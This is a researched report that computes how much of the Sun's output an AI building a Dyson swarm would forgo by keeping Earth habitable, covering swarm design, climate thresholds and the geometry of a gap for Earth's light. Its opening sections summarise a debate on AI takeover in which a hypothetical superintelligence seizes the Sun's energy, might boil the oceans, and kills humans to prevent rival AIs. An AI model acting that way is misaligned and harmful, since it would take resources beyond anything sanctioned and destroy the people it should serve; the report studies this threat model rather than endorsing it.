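# What keeping Earth habitable would cost an AI that captures the Sun's output

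## Capturing the Sun's output and the dispute over Earth's share

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of mirrors or solar panels that orbit a star and together catch much or all of its light. Nobody has built one, but the idea dates from 1960 and has become a standard example in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would have reason to surround the Sun, and by default its swarm would take the light that keeps Earth alive. Writers on both sides agree that the AI would give up a tiny share of the Sun's output if it left Earth its sunlight, but they disagree about what follows from this.

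### The Sun's output

Solar luminosity is the total power the Sun radiates in all directions. Instruments near Earth catch only a sliver of it, so astronomers measure the sunlight that falls on one square metre at a distance of one astronomical unit (AU), the mean distance from Earth to the Sun, and multiply by the area of a sphere of that radius. The International Astronomical Union (2015), in its *Resolution B3*, took 1,361 watts per square metre as the measured value:

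4π × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 3.83 × 10²⁶ W

The uncertainty is about 0.04 percent, far too small to affect anything in the dispute.

Humanity uses a tiny fraction of this power. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) put the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Dividing by the 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The International Energy Agency's figure is higher, at 655 exajoules according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026), or an average of 2.1 × 10¹³ watts. By either figure, the Sun emits roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. The Sun's total output in one second would meet the world's energy needs at the 2025 rate for about 600,000 years (own calculation).

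### From Dyson's shell to a swarm

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that astronomers look for the heat given off by advanced alien civilisations. He reasoned that any such civilisation would keep growing until it ran short of matter or energy. For a solar system like ours, he set those limits at the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, and the whole output of the star.

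He then argued that using so much was not absurd. Growth of one percent a year multiplies an economy by a trillion in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would need as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would come to two tonnes per square metre, forming a layer two to three metres thick, which is enough to live on and to hold the machinery. From outside, the system would look like a dark object at 200 to 300 kelvin, radiating the same power as the star, but in infrared. The captured energy comes out again as waste heat, some of which would reach Earth.

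Dyson meant a swarm of objects on independent orbits, according to Wright's (2020) review of the literature on Dyson spheres. Many readers had pictured a solid shell, and he corrected them the same year, calling a rigid shell "mechanically impossible". Wright explains that the gravitational pulls between a star and a uniform sphere around it cancel out wherever the star sits inside, so nothing keeps the shell centred. After any small push, it drifts until it hits the star, unless engines correct it. Pressure from the star's light does not help, because the net push on a closed shell is also zero. The star still pulls on each piece of the shell, and the material has to bear that load. An annotator on Fermat's Library, a website that hosts Dyson's paper, puts the stress at 2.4 × 10¹² newtons per square metre, more than twenty times what perfectly aligned chemical bonds could withstand.

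A collector on its own orbit is in free fall and carries almost no load, so it can be very thin. The difficulty is avoiding collisions. Every orbit circles the Sun's centre, so collectors that cover the Sun's poles must cross the paths of collectors near its equator. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), discussing work by the astronomer Brian Lacki, notes that only a limited number of belts fit into a swarm without crossing, and that covering all directions implies relative speeds comparable to the orbital speed. At Mercury's distance that speed is about 48 kilometres per second (own calculation). A real swarm might well miss some of the light. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so a swarm that missed one percent would lose about twenty million times as much light as falls on Earth.

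### The reference design

Estimating what an AI would give up by leaving Earth its share of sunlight requires a swarm of specific dimensions, such as the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens, and argued that a civilisation with a swarm could send probes to every reachable galaxy using about six hours of sunlight. The swarm consists of thin mirrors that concentrate light on heat engines, possibly combined with solar cells. The material comes from Mercury, and the mirrors orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun.

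| Quantity | Reference design |
| --- | --- |
| Distance from the Sun | 5.79 × 10¹⁰ m (0.39 AU) |
| Area of a sphere at that distance | 4.21 × 10²² m² |
| Mass of the mirrors | 1.65 × 10²³ kg, half of Mercury |
| Mass per square metre | 3.92 kg |
| Efficiency | one third |
| Usable power (own calculation) | 1.28 × 10²⁶ W |
| Time to take Mercury apart | 31 years and 85 days |
| Time to process and place each batch | 5 years |

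This design is about 500 times lighter per square metre than Dyson's shell, because it only has to collect light, not house people. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, a solid iron sheet would be half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call that ample and expect something closer to a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. The whole project uses less than 0.1 percent of the planets' mass.

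Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels supply the power to lift rock into space, factories turn the rock into collectors, and the new collectors beam power back to Mercury to lift more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a tenth of the available energy goes into lifting and that half of the material is suitable for collectors.

Their assumptions are enough to show how fast the loop runs (own calculation). A square metre at Mercury's distance receives about 9,090 watts. A third of that is usable, and a tenth of the usable power, about 303 watts, does the lifting. In a year it delivers 9.6 × 10⁹ joules. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so the square metre raises some 1,060 kilograms a year, and half of that makes about 135 square metres of new collector. These start work five years later. If A(t) is the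 collecting area at time t in years, then

dA/dt = 135 × A(t − 5)

An area that grows as eˢᵗ satisfies this when s × e⁵ˢ = 135, which gives s ≈ 0.98 per year, so the swarm doubles about every eight and a half months.

At that growth rate, 98 percent of Mercury's mass would leave in the last four years, which fits Armstrong and Sandberg's result that most of the loss comes in that period. The last batch then takes five years to process, so the swarm is complete about 36 years after the start. If the collectors were spread evenly with no gap left for Earth, sunlight on Earth would dim by less than one percent over the first three decades and then be cut off in under five years.

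The schedule is uncertain. It assumes full automation, and Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge problems they have not solved, such as how to cool Mercury's core while mining it. But they are right that the details change the timing less than one might expect. If each collector produced only a tenth as much new area, the doubling time would rise from eight and a half months to about thirteen and a half.

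### The dispute

Some optimists about superintelligence argue that the solar system holds so much energy and matter that an AI would have no use for Earth's and would leave the planet alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says this view is common among "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he replied with an analogy to Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. Earth's share of the sunlight corresponds to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault does not give a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

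Yudkowsky uses the analogy only to show that Arnault's wealth lets him afford a $77 cookie without giving him a reason to buy one. He does not expect trade to give a superintelligence a reason to leave Earth its sunlight either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The law does not guarantee that people could make more from Earth's sunlight, in goods a superintelligence values, than the superintelligence could. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

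The argument assumes an AI that wants all of the Sun's output, not just a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects such an AI because one with many different goals probably has at least one goal that more energy would always advance a little further, and because companies that build an unambitious AI will go on to build a more ambitious one. This prediction about minds could be wrong. An AI content with a small part of the Sun's output could place its collectors where they never shade Earth, and it would then give up almost nothing by sparing the planet's light.

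Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had made a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that an AI indifferent to life can use both the Sun and the biosphere, so it does not have to choose between them. He adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build a rival, which gives the AI a motive to remove them that is unrelated to resources. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the expense to keeping forty-one stones in your house, which would cost next to nothing but which you almost certainly do not do. They argue that there are countless negligible expenses, and that an AI would need a reason to take on this one.

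Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied in the comments under Soares's post. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He argued that so small a gain hardly matters, and that even a very weak preference about humans would settle the outcome. He put a trillionth of humanity's income at $100 a year, and said people spend more than that on all sorts of causes they barely care about. He also thought it hard to be confident that an AI would have no such preference, since messy minds pick up many small concerns.

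Christiano thought a weak preference could also work against people, and he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent. He worried most about AIs fighting one another, when a few days' lead could be decisive, and about weaker AIs killing people to win. Soares granted that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to satisfy that concern with an improved imitation of humanity, which he would still count as killing us.

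Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked through the same considerations in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he puts the chance of some small motive at perhaps 85 percent. It could come from the AI's own preferences, or from trade with others who care about human survival, such as aliens. Greenblatt says a small motive would fail if the AI were impatient and considered even a short delay a large loss, if several AIs were locked in a race, or if an AI never got round to something so unimportant to it. Allowing for these cases, he estimates about a 25 percent chance of human extinction after a takeover. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and the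 percentages are personal guesses.

A LessWrong comment, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" …*, points out that caring slightly about something need not mean giving it a slight share of one's resources. An AI might prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer whatever it could do with the extra resources, however few they were. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means a willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions the AI really faces, so a preference that always loses to more resources does not qualify. This clarifies his claim but also makes it more demanding, because the AI must care enough to give up the resources that keeping Earth habitable would actually take.

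The size of the cost therefore matters more to Christiano's and Greenblatt's argument than to Yudkowsky's, which works at any cost above zero. Their argument weakens as the cost rises, because an AI willing to give up a billionth of everything may not be willing to give up a thousandth. This report measures the cost and does not try to predict the AI's motives.

### Four kinds of cost

The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion covers only the energy in the sunlight that the AI would let reach Earth instead of collecting. The AI would give up this power continuously, for as long as the Sun shines and the planet is spared.

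Besides the sunlight itself, the AI would give up some collecting area and have to do extra engineering. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth move faster than Earth does, so they would keep crossing any opening that keeps pace with the planet. The AI may therefore have to leave out or redirect more collectors than Earth's share of the light would suggest. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* raises this problem and adds that infrared from the swarm would overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. The power lost and the work of maintaining the arrangement would depend heavily on the design.

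Matter is a fixed stock rather than a flow. An AI that spares Earth gives up the planet's rock and metal as building material. It also gives up the oceans, which Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it might otherwise boil away to cool its computers.

Finally, an AI that starts out on Earth could grow faster if it did not have to protect the planet's surface, and during the delay the expansion of the universe would carry distant galaxies permanently out of its reach. Christiano and Greenblatt guess that the delay would be around a month and probably less than a year, and both expect it to be the AI's largest loss from keeping Earth habitable.

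## The light Earth receives and the light it needs

### One part in 2.2 billion

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a small disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled the distance a to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πa². The intercepted fraction, meaning the share of the Sun's output that falls on Earth, is the first area divided by the second:

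f = πR² / 4πa² = (R / 2a)²

With a mean radius of 6.371 × 10⁶ metres and a distance of 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, this gives (own calculation)

f = (6.371 × 10⁶ / 2.992 × 10¹¹)² = (2.129 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 4.53 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion. Multiplied by the Sun's 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, it comes to 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts.

The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth varies only slightly with Earth's shape and orbit. The IAU puts Earth's radius at 6,378 kilometres at the equator and 6,357 at the poles, which give fractions of 4.54 and 4.51 parts in ten billion respectively. Earth's distance from the Sun varies by 1.7 percent either way over the year, so the fraction moves between about 4.4 parts in ten billion in July and 4.7 in January (own calculations).

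Multiplying the measured 1,361 watts per square metre by the area of Earth's disc, 1.275 × 10¹⁴ square metres, again gives 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts. The results have to agree because the figure for the Sun's total output rests on the same measurement, and both are only as accurate as the satellites' instruments. Until 2003 those instruments read too high, at about 1,365 watts per square metre during quiet times in the solar cycle. When a new instrument on the SORCE satellite read 0.35 percent lower, researchers at first thought it was faulty. *Greg Kopp's TSI Page* explains that the older instruments were wrong because their design let in stray light. The correction changed the number of watts but not the fraction of the Sun's output that Earth intercepts, which depends only on Earth's radius and its distance from the Sun.

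Published figures for the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth do not all agree. Yudkowsky gives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.0000000454 percent, which he took from OpenAI's model o1 and checked roughly by hand. This figure is correct and matches the value calculated from Earth's equatorial radius. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the fraction in the same sentence as both "0.0000045 percent" and one part in 2.2 billion, which differ by a factor of 100. The second is correct, so the percentage should be 0.000000045. The printed percentage equals one part in 22 million, an error that could come from converting the fraction to a percentage twice.

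The bioinformatics scientist Sam Clamons gives a third version in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, an article for Asimov Press. He writes that 10 billion Earths' worth of sunlight misses the planet, which is about four and a half times the actual number. He also puts the sunlight that reaches Earth at 122.4 million gigawatts (1.22 × 10¹⁷ watts), which is 30 percent too low for the light that arrives but almost exactly the amount that Earth absorbs.

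### Where the light goes

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,361 watts per square metre. Averaged over day and night and all latitudes, this is 340 watts per square metre, because a sphere has four times the area of a disc of the same radius. Earth reflects 100 of those 340 watts back to space, give or take 2, according to *Earth's Energy Budget Diagram* from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research. The ground, the oceans and the air absorb the other 240. Without clouds, Earth would reflect only 53.

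A planet that absorbs 240 watts per square metre warms up until it radiates 240 watts per square metre. The temperature at which a simple black surface would do so is the planet's effective temperature:

T = (240 / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^(1/4) ≈ 255 K

The number under the 240 is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to radiated power. The result, −18 °C, is Earth's temperature as seen from space. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer on average because greenhouse gases and clouds absorb much of the heat rising from it and send part of it back down.

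Living things use very little of this energy directly. Clamons estimates that crops, managed forests and grazing land absorb about 22,000 gigawatts for photosynthesis, wild land plants about 120,000, and ocean plankton about as much as the wild plants. The total is about 260,000 gigawatts, or 0.15 percent of the sunlight falling on Earth, and crops, managed forests and grazing land absorb 0.013 percent of that sunlight (own calculation).

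Plants need more light than that. Clamons starts from the carbon that plants fix and divides by a best-case efficiency of about 10 percent, which counts only the light a plant has absorbed and can use. Casey Handmer, one of the article's reviewers, points out that even the best plants, at the peak of their growth, turn only about 1 percent of the light that hits them into useful energy. At that efficiency, the same growth takes at least 1.5 percent of Earth's sunlight. That is still a small share, and Clamons adds that most plants run short of water, nitrogen or phosphorus before they run short of light.

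If an AI dimmed the Sun slightly, the danger to harvests would be cold, not lack of light. Nearly all the sunlight that plants don't use heats the planet, and it also drives the winds and evaporates the water that falls as rain.

### How much an AI could withhold

Losing the first few tenths of a percent of its sunlight would not harm Earth and might help. Because of greenhouse gases, Earth now absorbs about 1 watt per square metre more than it emits (Loeb, 2026, *Earth's Energy Imbalance*). It absorbs 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, so an AI that kept back 0.4 percent of it would stop the planet from gaining heat (own calculation). Smaller dips already occur naturally. When Venus crossed the face of the Sun in 2004 and 2012, Kopp's instrument recorded a drop of about 0.1 percent, roughly what a medium-sized sunspot causes.

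People have proposed going further, to offset global warming. Centauri Dreams' *Sunshade* (2023) describes a design by the physicist Greg Matloff for a square shade 2,000 kilometres across. It would sit 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, near a point where an object can keep pace with the planet, and would block about 2 percent of the sunlight. Matloff calculates that blocking 1.5 percent would be enough to lower Earth's effective temperature from 255 K to 254 K. This follows from the formula above: temperature varies with the fourth root of the power absorbed, so a 1.5 percent cut in sunlight lowers it by a little under 0.4 percent.

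Engineers are still working on such shades. *Deflective Sunshades* (2026), a design study with a European Space Agency author, describes mass as the main constraint on the classic proposal. Matloff's opaque version would weigh 800 million tonnes. An AI with a Dyson swarm would already have the material in place and would only need to narrow the opening it left for Earth.

The fourth-root formula understates the cooling at the surface. A colder planet has more ice, which reflects sunlight, and drier air, which traps less heat. Climate models include both effects. *Comparing different generations of idealized solar geoengineering simulations* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2021) collected results from 20 models that had run the same experiment. Each began with the pre-industrial climate, quadrupled the carbon dioxide in a single step, and dimmed the Sun until the planet's energy budget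 balanced again to within 0.1 watts per square metre. The average cut in sunlight needed was 4.14 percent for both the 13 older models and the 7 newer ones. Individual models ranged from 3.2 to 5 percent.

Cutting sunlight by about 2 percent therefore offsets one doubling of carbon dioxide. If a doubling warms the planet by 3 °C, a common central estimate, then each percent of dimming cools it by about 1.5 °C (own calculation), more than twice what the fourth-root formula gives. A 4 percent cut with no extra carbon dioxide would cool the planet by about 6 °C, roughly the difference between the pre-industrial climate and the coldest part of the last ice age. An AI that took the 4 percent could quadruple carbon dioxide to offset the cooling. In models, however, this leaves the tropics too cold and the poles too warm, and the extra gas would also make the oceans more acidic.

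Beyond this point the cooling can sustain itself. Spreading ice reflects more sunlight, which cools the planet and makes more ice, until the oceans freeze to the equator. Geologists call this state Snowball Earth, and some think the planet has been through it several times. In *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth*, Voigt and Marotzke (2009) looked for the point where it would begin today. They abruptly cut the sunlight in a climate model with modern continents and pre-industrial carbon dioxide, then ran the model until it settled or froze.

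| Sunlight remaining | What happened to the oceans |
| --- | --- |
| 94% | Sea ice reached 40° latitude after 1,000 years and was still spreading very slowly |
| 91% | Froze over in about 480 years |
| 87% | Froze over in 285 years |
| 75% | Froze over in about 110 years |
| 50% | Froze over in about 36 years |
| 25% | Froze over in 20 years |
| 0.01% | Froze over in 14 years |

The threshold in this model therefore lies between a 6 and a 9 percent cut in sunlight. Other models give similar thresholds. *The initiation of modern soft and hard Snowball Earth climates in CCSM4* (Yang, Peltier and Hu, 2012) found runaway freezing at a cut of 8 to 9 percent, compared with 10 to 10.5 percent in an earlier version of the same model. It attributes most of the difference to how the two versions treat the reflectivity of snow and sea ice. With carbon dioxide at 70 to 100 parts per million, about a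 third of the pre-industrial level or less, a 6 percent cut was enough.

An AI that wanted to save sunlight while keeping Earth habitable would have reason to stay well above the threshold. Even the run that did not freeze completely had sea ice at the latitude of Madrid and Beijing. Freezing also starts slowly and then speeds up. In Voigt and Marotzke's 91 percent run, the first half of the ocean took 431 years to freeze and the second half only 45. Stopping a freeze that is under way takes more light than preventing one. When Voigt and Marotzke raised the sunlight from 91 to 94 percent with 57 percent of the ocean under ice, the rest froze anyway, although 94 percent had been enough to prevent a total freeze starting from today's climate. Full sunlight still melted the ice when 88 percent of the ocean had frozen.

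### If the light stops

A swarm with no opening for Earth would pass quickly through these intermediate levels. The reference design grows at a rate of 0.98 per year near the end, so it would go from blocking 9 percent of the light to blocking all of it in ln(100/9) / 0.98 ≈ 2.5 years (own calculation).

Marotzke and Botzet (2007), in *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model*, simulated something very close to this. They started from the present climate and cut sunlight to a ten-thousandth of its normal strength. Land cooled first, and within about five years its annual average temperature was −20 °C or lower almost everywhere. The sea surface cooled more slowly because cold water sank and warmer water rose to replace it. At first the ocean gave off heat at nearly 10¹⁷ watts, about four fifths of what Earth normally absorbs from the Sun. This heat loss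 cooled the whole ocean to below 0 °C within ten years, and ice covered all of it by year 15. Temperatures on land then fell below −100 °C almost everywhere.

When the Sun came back on after year 19, the planet stayed frozen because it reflected 78 percent of the light, compared with about 30 percent today. Raising carbon dioxide to ten times its 1990 level did not thaw it, but raising it to a hundred times did. In a separate run, the Sun came back earlier, in year 12, when ice covered two thirds of the ocean, and nearly all the ice melted within 25 years.

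The model caps sea ice at about eight metres thick, which in effect adds some heat from below, so its results for the frozen state are less certain than those for the freeze itself. The climate's point of no return comes far too late to matter to anyone living on the surface. Without light, photosynthesis would stop, crops would die within weeks, and people would run out of food long before the tropical oceans froze. An AI that meant to keep Earth alive therefore could not shut off the light for a few years during construction, even though the oceans would recover once it was restored.

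### Keeping back the colours plants do not use

Plants photosynthesise mostly with light between 400 and 700 nanometres, roughly the range people can see. An AI could in principle cover the opening with a filter that let this light through and sent the rest to its collectors. A body at the Sun's temperature of 5,772 K emits 37 percent of its energy in that band, 12 percent at shorter wavelengths and 51 percent at longer ones (own calculation from Planck's law). The filter would therefore let the AI collect up to 63 percent of Earth's share.

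Plants would still have the light they use, but they would freeze. If Earth kept reflecting the same fraction of sunlight, its effective temperature would fall to 255 × 0.37^(1/4) ≈ 199 K, or −74 °C. When Voigt and Marotzke ran their model at 38 percent of normal sunlight, the oceans froze over in 26 years. Their run dimmed all wavelengths equally. A filter that passed only visible light would probably cool Earth more, because snow and ice reflect a larger share of visible light than of infrared.

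Carbon dioxide could not make up the loss. If each doubling replaces 2 percent of the sunlight, replacing 63 percent would take about thirty doublings, but fewer than twelve would turn the entire present atmosphere into carbon dioxide. The 2 percent figure surely stops holding long before then, but the shortfall is too large for that to matter. Stronger greenhouse gases or infrared from the swarm might do better. An AI that found some other way to heat the planet evenly could keep far more of the sunlight than these figures allow.

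Sending artificial light instead would not save the AI any power. The reference design turns a third of the sunlight it catches into usable power, so perfect lamps that matched natural sunlight watt for watt would use three times as much power as the AI would lose by leaving a gap for sunlight. Lamps restricted to the 400 to 700 nanometre band, which carries about 37% of sunlight's energy, would use 3 × 0.37 ≈ 1.1 times the power lost through the gap, and Earth would still freeze (own calculation).

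The least disruptive filter would remove only the harsher ultraviolet. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, proposes something like this for the distant future, when the Sun has grown too bright. A shade would block the Sun completely, and lasers powered by fusion near one of the giant planets would light Earth with the natural spectrum minus the UV-B and UV-C bands, which he calls biologically harmful. Those bands carry only about 2 percent of the Sun's energy, but UV-C creates the ozone layer, which warms the upper atmosphere by absorbing ultraviolet, and people and many animals need UV-B to make vitamin D in their skin.

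### A range for the light Earth needs

Harry's proposal also shows that Earth needs a certain number of watts, so the share of the Sun's output it needs shrinks as the Sun slowly brightens. In about a billion years, the brighter Sun will make Earth's surface too hot for life. In Harry's simulation, the Sun reaches 1.55 times its present output by the time it runs out of hydrogen in its core, nearly five billion years from now. An AI that held Earth's sunlight at today's level would then be passing on 4.5 / 1.55 ≈ 2.9 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output (own calculation), and blocking the extra sunlight would benefit anything living on Earth.

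With today's Sun, Earth needs between about 96 and 100 percent of the light it now receives to stay habitable. That is 1.67 to 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 4.35 to 4.53 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. At the lower end, the planet would need about four times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide to avoid an ice age. Some people might survive at 94 percent, but a further drop of two or three percentage points could freeze the oceans. The AI would gain little by dimming Earth's light, because going from the top of the range to the bottom would save it less than two parts in a hundred billion of the Sun's output. The range assumes that sunlight remains Earth's only important source of heat, and would change if a swarm warmed the planet with its own infrared.

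## The gap that lets sunlight through to Earth

### Why the gap is larger than Earth's share

Sunlight reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disc, which is 109 times as wide as Earth. If it all came from a single point at the Sun's centre, a swarm at Mercury's distance could supply Earth through a round hole 2,470 kilometres in radius. That hole would take up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm's surface, the same as Earth's share of the Sun's light. With the real Sun, a hole that size would show Earth a dot 1/170 as wide as the solar disc and let through 0.003 percent of normal sunlight (own calculation).

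To find the right size, take a point on the Sun's disc at distance s from its centre and a point on Earth's disc at distance e from its centre, both on the same side of the line that joins the two bodies. Light travels between them in a straight line. When it has covered a distance r out of the total a, it is s(1 − r/a) + e(r/a) away from the centre line. The outermost ray runs from the Sun's edge to Earth's edge, so the opening needs a radius of

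ρ = R_sun(1 − r/a) + R_earth(r/a)

The Sun's radius is 6.957 × 10⁸ metres, and the reference design sits at r/a = 0.387. This gives

ρ = 4.265 × 10⁸ + 0.025 × 10⁸ ≈ 4.29 × 10⁸ m

or 429,000 kilometres, a little more than the distance from Earth to the Moon. As a share of the whole sphere, the opening is (ρ/2r)² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one part in 73,000. That is some 30,000 times the usual figure. Nearly all of it comes from the Sun's width, and Earth's own size adds less than one percent to the radius.

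The gap shrinks quickly as the collectors move outwards (own calculation):

| Distance from the Sun | Radius of the gap | Share of the sphere | Multiple of Earth's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 AU | 627,000 km | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 970,000 |
| 0.39 AU (reference design) | 429,000 km | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 30,000 |
| 0.72 AU (Venus) | 199,000 km | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,900 |
| 0.9 AU | 75,000 km | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 170 |
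| 0.99 AU | 13,300 km | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 |
| 1 AU | 6,371 km | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |

An AI with little material would have reason to build close to the Sun, near the top of this table. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found that a builder without enough mass to catch most of a star's light does best to place each collector as close to the star as it can survive. A complete swarm at 0.1 AU needs a fifteenth of the reference design's area, but its gap for Earth takes up 32 times as large a share of the sphere.

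### Catching the light that misses Earth

The gap at Mercury's distance lets out about 5.3 × 10²¹ watts, but only one watt in 30,000 of that lands on Earth. The rest passes around the planet in a beam that has spread to a radius of 2.2 million kilometres by then. More collectors just beyond Earth could catch this light. If they covered the whole beam except for Earth's shadow, the AI would give up only the light that Earth absorbs or reflects, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

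These extra collectors would collect little power for their area. They would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ square metres, or 0.04 percent of the reference design's area, to recover 0.0014 percent of the Sun's output (own calculation). Each square metre would receive about 340 watts on average, compared with 9,090 at Mercury's distance. The collectors would also have to follow the beam, although those close to Earth's orbit would need less steering than those farther in because they move at nearly the planet's pace.

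The AI therefore loses between 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output through the gap, depending on how much it does to limit the spill. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the request to Arnault rises from $77 to as much as $2.3 million. The larger sum is still a very small part of his fortune, but it is well above the billionth that Christiano had in mind.

A swarm built entirely outside Earth's orbit would need no gap. In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, a student paper about a much smaller project, Smith (2021) preferred Mars to Mercury as a base because Mars is cooler and easier to reach. Collectors orbiting Mars could never shade Earth. But a complete sphere just beyond Earth's orbit would have 6.7 times the area of one at Mercury's distance. At the reference design's 3.92 kilograms per square metre, it would weigh 1.1 × 10²⁴ kilograms, more than three times as much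 as Mercury (own calculation). Its heat would also reach Earth from all sides.

### An empty band around the swarm

Because Earth moves, the gap has to move too. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, compared two ways to manage this in the reference design. The first is an exclusion band, a strip left permanently empty all the way around the swarm in the plane of Earth's orbit. It would be as wide as Earth looks from the Sun, about 0.005 degrees, and would cover 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. The collectors outside it could remain simple passive mirrors. The second is active dodging, in which each collector uses sensors and an engine to move aside whenever it is about to block Earth's light. Only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere then has to be empty at any moment, but the engines add mass and construction time. Drescher leaves the choice open because it depends on whether collecting area or engineering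 is scarcer.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point. When its true size is included, active dodging has to clear the whole gap, which is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and a collector in the middle has to move 429,000 kilometres rather than 2,470. The band also grows, to about 0.7 percent of the sphere, more than 170 times Drescher's figure. This is because the share of a sphere within an angle δ of its equator is sin δ, and here δ = ρ/r = 0.0074 radians, or 0.42 degrees. The wider band would let out 2.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 16 million times Earth's share (own calculation).

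An AI that kept such a band empty could not use orbiting collectors, because every orbit around the Sun either crosses the plane of Earth's orbit or lies in it. The Sun's gravity pulls every collector towards the Sun's centre, so a collector in free orbit stays in a flat plane that contains that centre. Earth's orbit also lies in a plane through the Sun's centre. Two different planes that share a point share a whole line, so a collector in a tilted orbit passes through the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every circuit, at opposite sides of the Sun, whether its orbit is tilted by one degree or passes over the Sun's poles. A collector with no tilt never leaves the plane.

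A collector crossing the plane of Earth's orbit blocks Earth's sunlight only if Earth is in line with it and the Sun at that moment. At Mercury's distance, the gap moves at 11.5 kilometres per second to keep pace with Earth, while the collectors travel at 48. How often a collector enters the gap depends on the tilt of its orbit (own calculation). One that orbits in Earth's plane enters the gap every 116 days and takes six and a half hours to cross it, much like Mercury passing across the face of the Sun. One on a polar orbit takes up to five hours, but enters the gap only about once every fifty years on average.

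### Timing the crossings

The AI could choose orbits in which collectors never pass between Earth and the Sun. A collector 0.397 AU from the Sun completes an orbit in exactly a quarter of a year, so it crosses the plane of Earth's orbit on the same dates every year. If it doesn't pass between Earth and the Sun on those dates one year, it never will, as long as something keeps it on schedule.

With timed orbits, the AI would have to leave about 2 percent of the places on an orbit over the poles empty. Earth's light path takes about 0.85 days to pass each of the orbit's two crossing points, and a collector that arrives during either window would block sunlight headed for Earth. Together the windows rule out 1.7 days of every 91-day circuit. The share of empty places rises to about 3 percent for an orbit tilted by 30 degrees, and at tilts below about 0.8 degrees no place is safe (own calculation).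 Timed orbits therefore waste over a thousand times as much collecting area as the gap itself, because each empty place has to stay empty all year to keep the path clear for a few hours.

Steering collectors around the gap wastes less. A collector on a polar orbit can miss the gap by shifting the time it crosses Earth's orbital plane, and the shift needed is at most 0.44 days either way. If the AI plans a year ahead, this takes a push of about 19 metres per second, and an equal push afterwards to bring the collector back. Each collector would have to do this roughly once in fifty years, and an ion engine with an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres per second would use up about 0.13 percent of the collector's mass each time (own calculation). In a full swarm, though, the collectors on either side would have to move as well to make room. Changing the timing doesn't help collectors in Earth's own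 plane, since they overtake the planet anyway.

### Turning edge-on

A thin collector can stay in the gap if it can turn its edge towards Earth. A sheet one kilometre wide and half a millimetre thick blocks less than a millionth as much sunlight edge-on as it does face-on. In an evenly spread swarm, one collector in 73,000 is in the gap at any moment, so the swarm loses 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of its output. If each quarter turn took an hour, turning would add up to a fifth to this loss. A single collector in Earth's plane, which crosses the gap three times a year, would lose about 0.24 percent of its output (own calculation).

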